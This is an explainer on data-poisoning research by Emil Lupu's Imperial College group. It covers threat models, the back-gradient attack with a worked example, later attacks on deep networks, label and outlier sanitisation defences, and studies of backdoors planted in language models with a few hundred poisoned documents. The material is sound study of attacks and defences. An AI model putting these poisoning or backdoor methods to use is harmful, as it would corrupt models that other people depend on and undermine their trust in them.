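# Data poisoning and adversarial machine learning research by Emil Lupu's group at Imperial College London

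## The group and the problem of poisoned training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who can add or alter some of the training examples can make the model worse overall or wrong in one particular way. Emil Lupu, Professor of Computer Systems at Imperial College London, leads the Resilient Information Systems Security (RISS) group in the Department of Computing. Since 2017 the group has studied how much harm such an attacker can do and how a defender can limit it.

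### Training, poisoning and evasion

To build a spam filter, developers collect emails and label each one as spam or legitimate. These labeled emails are the training set. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of examples, and training is the search for parameters that make the loss small on the training set. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

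Hyperparameters are settings that this loop does not adjust, such as the size of the nudge and the strength of regularisation, a penalty added to the loss that keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Practitioners often choose hyperparameters by trying several values and comparing the results on a validation set, clean examples kept out of training.

A poisoning attack alters or adds training data to damage the model. PDFRate, an online tool that examined PDF files for hidden malware, allowed users to confirm or dispute its verdicts. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) used PDFRate to illustrate the danger. If a service updates its model from user feedback, a malicious user can gradually degrade the detector by deliberately giving wrong feedback. The researchers reported no actual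 attack of this kind on PDFRate.

An evasion attack alters an input to a model that has already been trained and leaves the training data alone. Lupu and Luis Muñoz-González, his most frequent co-author on poisoning, give an example in *Securing Machine Learning*, an explainer for the European cybersecurity project CONCORDIA. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed that a few small stickers on the road could make Tesla's Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. The stickers changed nothing in the car's software, so the car drives as before once they are removed, whereas a poisoned model stays damaged for every user until someone repairs or replaces it.

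Backdoor attacks combine elements of both. The attacker poisons the training data or tampers with the training software so that a chosen pattern in the input will later trigger a planted response. The model performs well on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

### The threat model

The group's studies describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Barreno, Huang and their colleagues proposed this framework before the group's own work, in papers between 2006 and 2011, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli, of the University of Cagliari, extended it in 2014. Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and Ambra Demontis, also of Cagliari, co-wrote the 2017 paper.

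An attacker may aim to violate a system's integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity violation lets malicious activity through while the system otherwise works normally, as when one sender's spam reaches the inbox. An availability violation disrupts normal operation, such as by making a spam filter too inaccurate to use. A privacy violation extracts information about the system, its users or its data. Any of these can be targeted at specific examples or users, or indiscriminate.

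Muñoz-González and colleagues added error specificity. Earlier poisoning research had covered only two-class problems, where a wrong answer can only be the other class. A model that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, so it can misread an 8 in nine ways. An error-generic attacker accepts any of these errors, while an error-specific attacker wants a particular one, such as reading 8s as 3s. Some other researchers use "targeted" for this second distinction, which often causes confusion when comparing papers.

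A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the training data, the features (the quantities that the model takes as input), the learning algorithm and its loss, and the trained parameters. Limited knowledge usually takes one of two forms. With surrogate data, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect similar data from elsewhere. With a surrogate learner, the attacker has the real training data but builds the attack against a substitute model. Success then depends on transferability, the extent to which an attack built against one model also harms another. The surrogate-learner setting also covers an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but cannot solve the mathematics of attacking it directly.

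An attacker's capability is how much of the training data they control and what changes they can make to it. Attackers often can't choose the labels. If a security company labels the files it collects, the attacker has to craft a file that will receive the desired label, which restricts what the file can contain. Muñoz-González and colleagues represent such limits by defining a space of permitted modifications to a given set of examples.

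### The attack as an optimisation problem

With these pieces in place, the strongest poisoning attack becomes the solution of a bilevel optimisation problem, an optimisation problem that contains another:

$$
\max_{\mathcal{D}_p \in \Phi} \; L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \hat{w})
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_p,\, w)
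$$

In the right-hand part, the learner combines the clean training set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ with the poisoning points $\mathcal{D}_p$, which the attacker has placed or altered, and finds the parameters $\hat{w}$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, including any regularisation penalty. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks the poisoning points from the permitted set $\Phi$ for which those parameters give the largest loss $L$ on the clean validation data $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}$. The validation set stands in for the inputs that the model will receive in use, so the attacker needs a clean sample that resembles them.

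This is the error-generic version. For an error-specific attack, the attacker relabels the validation set with the desired mistakes (8s marked as 3s) and looks for poisoning points that minimize the loss on those false labels.

The effect of a poisoning point on the validation loss is hard to calculate because the point acts only through training. Moving it slightly leads the model to slightly different parameters, and the attacker would have to retrain the model to know the effect exactly. Before 2017, researchers avoided retraining by using equations that hold at the exact end point of training, which in practice restricted them to simple models with a single well-defined optimum. The 2017 paper's method, back-gradient optimisation, instead runs the training steps backwards, which extends the attack to neural networks.

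Such an attack assumes full knowledge of the victim's data, model and parameters, which few real attackers have. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that this assumption may be unrealistic, but justify it as a worst-case evaluation that gives an upper bound on the damage. Imperial College London gives the same reason in its account of the group's research, saying that optimal attacks reveal what an attacker can achieve. A defence that copes with randomly wrong labels may still fail against points chosen using knowledge of the model, and only a strong attack will expose that failure.

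The bound calls for some caution, though. Gradient methods find a local maximum of the damage, which may not be the global one, so a computed attack proves that at least that much damage is possible. The formula also assumes that the learner trains on all the data it receives without inspecting it.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, question that last assumption. The most harmful points can differ sharply from the clean data, and a defender who notices them may discard the whole training set, which defeats the attack. On this view, the attacker to fear accepts less damage per point to go unnoticed, so the worst attack on a defended learner differs from the worst attack on an undefended one.

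### From sensor networks to training data

Lupu came to machine learning from the security of networks and physical systems. His Imperial College London staff profile, *Professor Emil Lupu*, lists the Ponder policy systems for network management and access control, which he created with Morris Sloman and Naranker Dulay. It also lists work on attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder can take through a network. He co-directs RITICS, a British research institute for connected cyber-physical systems, and from 2016 to 2021 he was deputy director of PETRAS, a national centre for the security of internet-connected devices. Much of this research concerns resilience, a system's ability to keep operating after an attacker has taken over part of it.

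Lupu studied corrupted data before the poisoning papers. Wireless sensor networks detect events such as fires, intruders or heart attacks, and an attacker who takes over some sensors can fake an event or hide a real one. In *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Event Detection Wireless Sensor Networks*, Illiano and Lupu (2015) proposed an algorithm that identifies the false measurements and estimates the true ones, even when several compromised sensors collude. They evaluated it on three datasets from different deployments. In a survey from the same year, *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015), they explain that collusion is the main difficulty because several compromised sensors can together imitate an ordinary fault or a plausible event.

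Vittorio Illiano's doctoral thesis under Lupu, *Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections* (2018), tested detection against automated attacks designed to evade it, whereas earlier techniques had assumed simplistic attacks. For the extreme case in which the attacker controls most of the network, Illiano added software attestation, a more resource-intensive check on whether a sensor still runs its proper code.

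A false sensor reading misleads these systems about the present, while a false training example affects the predictions a model makes afterwards. But the defender is in much the same position in both cases, with data from many sources, some of them hostile, and no reliable way of knowing which. The sensor research also dealt with worst cases, and according to Lupu's profile it produced techniques for characterising an adversary's "worst possible injections".

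Some researchers worked on both subjects. Andrea Paudice and Muñoz-González joined Illiano and Lupu on *Determining Resilience Gains From Anomaly Detection for Event Integrity* (2018), a sensor-network paper. That year, according to Lupu's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, Paudice was also first author of two papers on finding and correcting poisoned training examples.

Muñoz-González came to the group with a doctorate on Gaussian processes, a statistical method for regression, from Carlos III University in Madrid. He co-wrote the group's poisoning papers from 2017 to 2026 and is now at the University of Alcalá. Kenneth Co joined as a doctoral student in April 2018 and worked mainly on evasion. His thesis, *Understanding and mitigating universal adversarial perturbations for computer vision neural networks* (2022), is about single fixed changes that make a model misclassify many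 different images. Javier Carnerero-Cano wrote his thesis on poisoning, with Lupu and Muñoz-González as supervisors and funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body. He received his doctorate in July 2024 and has since moved to IBM Research in Dublin.

### Language models and the work since 2024

Most of the group's experiments used models that are small by present standards. Lupu addressed large language models (LLMs) in a discussion paper, *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a working group at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. One of his co-authors was Pavel Laskov, who had published an early poisoning attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier, with Biggio and Blaine Nelson in 2012. The paper examines which parts of the existing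 threat model still apply to LLMs and reports no experiments.

They infer that poisoning the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is unlikely to damage a model universally but could feasibly damage it in particular contexts. Developers train base models on huge public datasets, which an attacker can easily contaminate, but the contaminated share will probably stay small. Their example of a targeted attack, from earlier research by others, makes a model give a wrong or garbled answer whenever a prompt contains the name "Joe Biden". They also point out that because much of the training data is public, an attacker can read it and target topics that it covers sparsely. An outsider therefore already has a large part of what the threat model calls perfect knowledge.

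Later stages of training offer smaller and more concentrated targets. Companies fine-tune a base model by training it further on a modest set of specialised examples, and may know little about where the model came from or who trained it. Ratings from paid annotators and conversations with users can also feed back into training. This is the PDFRate problem on a much larger scale, and Debar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such feedback to degrade a model gradually. They are particularly pessimistic about backdoors because developers build a language model to perform many tasks, and a backdoor may be "just yet another task".

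One question they left open was how much poisoned data an attack needs. Ten months later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gave a partial answer. If the number of samples needed hardly changes as models and datasets grow, the share needed shrinks towards zero, so a low percentage of bad data is poor grounds for reassurance. The result does not overturn the 2024 inference about universal damage, which is a more demanding goal than a response to one trigger. But it suggests that the feasible attacks need less poisoned data than a reader of the 2024 paper might have supposed.

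In November 2025 Lupu co-organised a second Dagstuhl seminar, this one on language models. Its report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, includes the results of a working group in which he and Carnerero-Cano took part. The working group outlined a way to assess a whole application and not only the model inside it. Assessors start with the business harm, trace it back to concrete vulnerabilities, and then consider both the easiest route of attack and the total exposure across all routes.

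The stealthy-attack paper followed in January 2026. It deals with regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, as in the monitoring of aircraft engines. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider an attacker who wants both to increase the model's error and to lower the risk of detection, and they vary the balance between the two objectives. They also assume that the attacker controls a large fraction of the training data, which many researchers would find generous to the attacker. They defend this assumption by arguing that sensors from the same supplier share vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort, and can then spread the damage over many small changes.

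The researchers computed the attacks against an undefended model and then tried them on defended ones, using real-world datasets. The existing defences failed to stop the attacks and in some cases left the model worse off than no defence. The attacker in these tests did not know which defence was in place but did know the training data, the features and the model, so the result is stronger evidence that the defences are weak than that an outsider could easily mount the attack. Their own defence, BayesClean, rejects points according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. Unlike most earlier methods, it does not require the defender to guess beforehand what fraction of the data is bad. It improved on those methods when the attack was stealthy and used many poisoning points.

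## The 2017 back-gradient attack

To improve a poisoning point without retraining the model after every small move, an attacker has to calculate how moving the point would shift the trained parameters. Multiplying that shift by the effect of the parameters on the validation loss gives the direction to move the point.

### Attacks through optimality conditions

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used equations instead of a training run to calculate how a poisoning point changes the model. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and its trained parameters satisfy a known set of optimality conditions. These conditions must still hold when the poisoning point moves a little, which determines how the parameters shift. They copied a training example, gave it the other class's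 label, and moved it step by step in the direction that increased the validation loss.

The researchers tested the attack on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, a single poisoning point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack also visibly altered the poisoning point, straightening the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 until it looked more like a 1.

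By the account of Muñoz-González and colleagues, Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu brought such attacks into one framework in 2015. It covers models with a convex training loss, which has the shape of a single bowl, so that any point where the slope is zero is the minimum. If the validation loss depends on the poisoning point $x$ only through the parameters $w$, the optimality condition leads to

$$
\frac{dL}{dx} = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L
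$$

where $L$ is the validation loss and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. The last factor is the effect of the parameters on the validation loss, and the first is the pull of the point on the training gradient. The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which has a row and a column for every parameter.

For a model with $p$ parameters, storing that matrix takes memory of order $p^2$, and inverting it takes time of order $p^3$. The largest network in the 2017 paper has over 450,000 parameters, so its matrix would have about 200 billion entries and fill some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. An attacker can avoid building the matrix by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with vectors. But the formula holds only where training has fully converged, and developers usually stop training a neural network before that point.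 To use the formula, an attacker would have to retrain the network to high precision after every small change to the poisoning data.

### Stepping backwards through training

Back-gradient optimisation differentiates the training steps themselves, so the model does not have to reach an optimum. Justin Domke had used the idea in 2012, and Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, developed it to tune thousands of hyperparameters at once. They also treated training images as hyperparameters. Starting from ten blank images, they adjusted the pixels to make a model trained on those images do well on validation data. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to make the model do badly:

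1. Copy a training example and give it a wrong label, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus this point for $T$ steps of gradient descent, then stop.
3. Go through the $T$ steps from last to first, adding up the point's effect on the final validation loss.
4. Move the point slightly in the direction that raises the loss, bring it back into the permitted set if it has left it, and return to step 2. Finish when the loss barely rises any more.

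The attacker optimises multiple poisoning points one at a time, keeping the others fixed, and makes several passes if necessary. The attack also treats the learner's hyperparameters as fixed, a simplification that the group dropped in its later work on regularisation.

Step 3 keeps two running quantities. The first, $dw$, is the sensitivity of the final validation loss to the weights (the model's parameters) at the current stage of training, and it starts as $\nabla_w L$. The second, $dx$, is the accumulated effect of the poisoning point, and it starts at zero. For each training step of size $\eta$, the attacker updates them as follows:

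$$
dx \leftarrow dx - \eta\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,dw, \qquad
dw \leftarrow dw - \eta\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})\,dw
$$

The first update adds the point's influence on that training step. The second converts sensitivity to the weights after the step into sensitivity to the weights before it. Both need only matrix-vector products, which the attacker can estimate by comparing two gradients.

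A standard backward pass would have to store the weights from every training step, which takes a lot of memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead undo the steps one by one and recompute the earlier weights as they go.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the model has a single weight $w$. The clean data contribute $\tfrac12 w^2$ to the training loss and pull the weight towards zero, while the poisoning point contributes $\tfrac12 (w-x)^2$ and pulls it towards $x$. The validation loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, so the attacker wants the weight to end up far from zero. The training gradient is $2w - x$.

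Let $x = 2$, with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.25. The first gradient is −2, which moves the weight to 0.5. The second is −1, which moves it to 0.75. Training stops there, although full training would have brought the weight to 1.

The backward pass starts with $dw$ at 0.75. The second derivatives are −1 (for $x$ and $w$ together) and 2 (for $w$ alone). Undoing the second training step adds 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to $dx$ and halves $dw$ to 0.375. Undoing the first adds 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.09375 to $dx$. The back-gradient is the sum of these, 0.28125, which is positive, so the attacker increases $x$. Increasing $x$ by that amount and retraining for two steps raises the validation loss from about 0.28 to 0.37.

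The optimality formula, applied after full training, gives 0.5. Stopping early underestimated the point's effect but gave the correct direction. With more training steps, the back-gradient would approach 0.5. When a model has many parameters, stopping early can also make the direction less accurate.

The reversal introduces a second approximation. To recover the weight before the last step, the attacker should add back the gradient that produced the step, −1, but computing it requires the earlier weight, which the attacker no longer has. The published algorithm instead uses the gradient at the later weight, here −0.5, and recovers 0.625 rather than the true value of 0.5. Another step back gives 0.4375 rather than 0. These errors do not change the back-gradient in this example, because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a neural network, the second derivatives vary with the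 weights, so the errors affect the back-gradient, although smaller training steps reduce them.

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, count even gradient descent without momentum as non-reversible. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, which makes the steps exactly reversible in theory. Maclaurin and colleagues used momentum for this reason, but found that rounding ruined the reversal in practice, because each forward step discards a few bits and the backward pass magnifies the resulting error. They therefore stored the discarded bits, which still took about 200 times less memory than storing every weight when the momentum setting was 0.9.

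### Spam, ransomware and transferability

The first experiments used two security datasets. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and describes each by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other dataset contains 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless applications, each described by 400 yes-or-no features of its behaviour, such as changes to files. The attack targeted two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline, and a small neural network with one hidden layer of ten units.

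In each of ten random splits of the data, the victim trained on 100 examples and the attacker added up to 20 poisoning points. The attacker knew everything about the victim and had 400 clean validation examples. On Spambase, poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the neural network. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the two linear classifiers.

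The researchers then tested transferability by building poisoning points against one model and using them on the other two. They say nobody had measured this systematically for poisoning before, although it was well known for evasion. Points built against one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other, and less but still noticeable damage to the neural network. Points built against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

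An attacker who does not know the victim's algorithm can therefore still do harm, and may do best by substituting a simple one. However, the test favored the attacker, who used a different algorithm but had the victim's exact training data.

### Handwritten digits and a deep network

On MNIST, the researchers attacked a ten-class logistic regression model trained on 1,000 images. Their error-generic attack almost doubled the error with less than 6% poisoning points, a far larger increase than random label flipping caused with the same number. The error-specific attack aimed to make the model classify 8s as 3s, and started from images of those two digits with their labels swapped. Less than 4% poisoning points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. Most of the misclassified 8s were mistaken for 3s, and the attack had little effect on the other digits.

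The last experiment tested whether the method extends to deep learning. Earlier in 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had produced poisoning points for a deep network by freezing all but its last layer, so that they only had to attack a logistic classifier. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked every layer of a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small learned filters. They used only images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and added 10 poisoning points to 1,000 training images.

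The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% under random label flips. The poisoning points also failed to transfer between the two models. Those built against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those built against the network affected logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

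This result could mean that the network resists poisoning or that the attack failed to find the harmful points. The poisoned images are a reason to consider the second explanation. Those built against the network look identical to the originals, while those built against logistic regression are visibly altered. The researchers thought the shape of the network's decision function might explain this difference, as it does for evasion attacks, but left the question open. The images would also look unchanged if the optimiser got a poor gradient and hardly moved its points.

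In the paper's conclusion, the researchers name the lack of an extensive evaluation on deep networks as their main limitation. They say only that such networks seem more resilient in preliminary tests. Their statement that a small fraction of poisoned data can significantly compromise neural networks is based on results from the network with ten hidden units.

### Later attacks on deep networks

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, concluded that the 2017 attack does not work on deep networks and attributed this to two flaws in the method. Numerical error grows with every step of the backward pass, and the attack went back through 60 to 200 steps. The poisoning points also fit one network too closely, whereas the victim's network starts from random weights that the attacker cannot know. MetaPoison goes back through only two training steps but averages over 24 substitute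 networks at different stages of training, and restarts each from new random weights when its training ends.

Poisoning points made this way worked against networks trained from scratch and against Google's commercial AutoML service, but the goal was much narrower than in 2017. The attacker wanted the model to misclassify one chosen image, such as by labelling a particular parrot as a dog, while staying accurate on everything else.

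In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu made the most direct check of how much the 2017 attack reduces overall accuracy. They reran it on the full MNIST dataset, with 42,000 training images and poisoned images equal to 3% of that number, and compared it with their own attack.

| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Back-gradient attack: accuracy lost, computing time | Lu and colleagues' attack: accuracy lost, computing time |
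|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 points, 27 hours | 2.79 points, 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 points, 239 hours | 1.50 points, 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 points, 2,153 hours | 1.11 points, 75 hours |

The attack takes 2,153 hours (about 90 days) mostly because it generates poisoning points one at a time. Lu and colleagues instead train a separate network to produce all the points together. They train it with the optimality formula that the 2017 paper had set aside, using conjugate gradients to avoid the large matrix. They also found that the back-gradient attack weakens as the training set grows, even when the share of poison stays at 3%, so the damage measured in 2017 on sets of 100 or 1,000 examples is a poor guide to the damage on larger sets.

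Their attack also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a much deeper convolutional network, by 5.54 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they adapted MetaPoison to reduce overall accuracy, it lowered the network's accuracy by only 2.05 points. A method's success against one chosen image evidently does not carry over to reducing overall accuracy.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) went further in a second paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They first corrupt a trained model's weights directly, which is easy and very damaging. They then search for poisoning points that cancel the training gradient at those weights, so that training does not move the model away from them. With 3% poison, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.73 points. They estimate that reproducing the bad weights exactly would take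 far more poison, about 1.3 poisoning points for every clean example.

Much of that damage may depend on poisoned images with pixel values outside the valid range. When Lu and colleagues clipped their poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss for a convolutional network fell from 9.55 points to 5.87. Engstrom and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with pixel values kept within the valid range, and it reduced accuracy by less than one point.

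Engstrom and colleagues' own attack stayed within that range and did far more harm. Replacing 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) cut accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data.

They solve essentially the same problem as the 2017 attack, which is to find the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoning points, through the whole of training, and use it to increase that loss. They call this gradient a metagradient. They cite Maclaurin and colleagues' work on reversible learning but not the 2017 poisoning paper, so the two attacks are better described as related than as successive versions of one method.

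They differ in how they recover the earlier weights. Engstrom and colleagues save the training state at a few steps and replay the steps in between with all randomness fixed, which reproduces the weights exactly. The number of saved states grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Exact gradients were often infinite or useless for ordinary training procedures, because tiny changes to the data could change the result unpredictably. The researchers therefore altered the victim's network and training so that the result responded more smoothly to changes in the data, for example by scaling down the final layer's output. A real attacker has no such control, so they also tested the poisoned data on an ordinary training procedure, and accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

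In the 2025 test, poisoning 2.5% of the training data cut a deep network's accuracy by ten points. This is the best evidence that the 2017 experiment understated the danger to deep networks. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2017 experiment poisoned only 1% of the data and used an easier task, but its null result was probably due in large part to a weak attack. The attacker in the 2025 test still knew the training set and could run the training procedure many times.

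### Backdoors in language models

The largest poisoning experiments instead planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens (word fragments that a language model processes). The attack needed no gradients or bilevel optimisation.

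The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

These figures do not directly refute the 2017 finding, because a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas the 2017 attacker wanted to reduce it.

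A general loss of accuracy is probably harder to cause than a planted response to a rare trigger phrase, because clean data counteract it. Each correctly labelled 8 helps a digit classifier learn to read 8s properly, and a larger training set contains more of them. The trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so very little of the training data counteracts the planted response.

In a separate test, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text alone. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release.

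## Filtering out bad data and bad updates

The attacks described so far assume that the learner trains on all the data it receives. In 2018 the group began to study data sanitisation, which means removing or correcting suspicious training examples before training. In 2019 it published an attack that tests such filters and a filter for models that many participants train together.

### Removing outliers

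An attacker with only a few poisoning points needs each to have a large effect. On a linear classifier, a mislabelled point can shift the boundary more the further it lies from the clean data, so an optimised attack tends to push its points outwards. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two small clusters of points in a plane. The attack moved its single poisoning point to the edge of the permitted square, which shifted the boundary between the classes considerably but left the point far from the genuine points with the same label.

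A defender could therefore hope to find such points by distance alone. The proposed filter works as follows:

1. Collect some trusted examples, which people have checked, and separate them by class.
2. Give each trusted example an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. Set a threshold for each class, for example the score that 99% of its trusted examples stay below.
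4. Score every new, untrusted example against the trusted examples with the same label, and discard it if the score is above the threshold.

The defender need not know which learning algorithm will use the data or how much of it is bad. But the trusted examples must be clean, because an attacker who can poison them can also distort the filter.

The researchers tested five ways of computing the score against an attack based on the optimality formula. On Spambase, with 200 training emails, 20% poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%. The distance-based filters held it to 12% or less. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, with 800 training images, the same share of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the better filters brought it down to about 7%. A score based on how densely the data are packed did best on Spambase and worst on MNIST. The researchers suspect that density is hard to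 estimate for images with 784 pixels.

In these experiments, the filter had as much trusted data as the classifier had training data (200 emails and 800 images). Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data can train on that alone. Doing so here should have given errors near the clean figures of 11.2% and 3.7%, which is at least as good as filtering on Spambase and clearly better on MNIST. The study shows that optimised poisoning points can be detected by distance, but not that a small trusted set can protect a much larger untrusted one, which is when a defender would need the filter.

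Label flipping proved harder to filter. The attacker changes only the labels of training examples, so every poisoning point is still a genuine email or image. When Paudice and colleagues flipped labels at random on Spambase, 20% poisoning raised the error to 18.0%, and the filter reduced it only to 14.9%. Without a filter, the optimised attack did more damage than random flipping, but with the filter it did less.

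### Correcting labels

The group defended against flipped labels by relabelling suspicious examples instead of discarding them. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the most common label among the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training example. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold $\eta$, between 0.5 and 1, they assign that label to the example. The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

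Suppose that $k$ is 5 and $\eta$ is 0.8. An attacker has labelled an ordinary office email as spam, but its five nearest neighbours are all legitimate. The share is 1, so the rule restores the correct label. A shop's newsletter that its readers signed up for is correctly labelled legitimate, but it uses the vocabulary of advertising, and four of its five nearest neighbours are spam. The share is 0.8, so the rule wrongly relabels the newsletter as spam. A threshold of 0.9 would keep the newsletter's correct label, but it would also leave a flipped label in place whenever even one of the five neighbours had the same label.

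The researchers expect mistakes of this kind mainly where the two classes overlap. They argue that the rule should relabel a similar fraction of honest examples in each class, so the boundary hardly moves. That is plausible for classes of similar size and spread, but if the overlap is lopsided, most of the wrong labels could fall on one side.

They tested the rule on a linear classifier with 100 training examples from each of three datasets, Spambase, MNIST 1s and 7s, and a breast cancer dataset. The attacker chose the label flips that most increased the validation loss. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the breast cancer data, 4.5 on Spambase and 6.0 on MNIST. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its clean level on the breast cancer data and Spambase, and rose very slightly on MNIST. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse,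 presumably because of mistakes like the one with the newsletter.

The rule compares untrusted examples only with one another, but the researchers used 100 clean validation examples to choose $k$. The best $k$ depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the defender does not know. On the breast cancer data, a large $k$ worked better under heavy poisoning, and a small one did slightly better when there was little or none. The threshold mattered more than $k$. The main experiments used 0.5, the most aggressive setting, and higher values left more of the flipped labels in place.

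### Poison that resembles real data

The outlier filter had been tested against an attack that did not account for filters. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) studied what a more careful attacker could do in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*. They adapted the generative adversarial network, a technique for producing realistic artificial images in which two neural networks are trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their system, pGAN, adds a classifier that stands in for the victim's model and trains on a mixture of real and generated examples. The generated examples all carry a label chosen by the attacker.

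Training pGAN means solving

$$
\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\,V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\,W(C,G)
$$

where $V$ measures how well the discriminator $D$ separates real from generated examples, and $W$ is the classifier $C$'s training loss with a minus sign. The generator $G$ makes the whole expression small, which means producing examples that are both hard to recognise and bad for the classifier. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, fixes the balance. At 1 the system is an ordinary generative network that imitates real data, and at 0 only the damage counts.

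In a test with two overlapping clusters, lowering $\alpha$ moved the generated points from the middle of the class they imitated towards the region where the classes meet. With $\alpha = 0$, the points lay entirely outside the genuine data.

The main experiments trained neural networks to tell 3s from 5s, or sneakers from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. The defender applied one of the group's 2018 outlier filters, fitted on 500 trusted images per class and set to keep 95% of genuine images. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the most aggressive setting in this comparison, the error on digits rose from 2.5% to just over 12% when 40% of the training data was poison. The attack did less damage at higher values of $\alpha$, and less to the clothing classifier than to the digit classifier. Many of the poisoned clothing images look like high-top sneakers, which a person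 could reasonably call ankle boots.

At every setting of $\alpha$ from 0.1 up, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poisoned digits than of the genuine ones. Real handwriting includes oddities, whereas the generator mostly produced typical-looking digits. Even with $\alpha$ at 0, the filter caught few poisoned digits, perhaps because a 3 labelled as a 5 still lies close to real 5s. On this task, $\alpha$ affected the damage much more clearly than the risk of detection. The researchers describe more aggressive poisoning points as standing out as outliers, but this effect appeared mainly in the two-cluster test and hardly at all with the digits.

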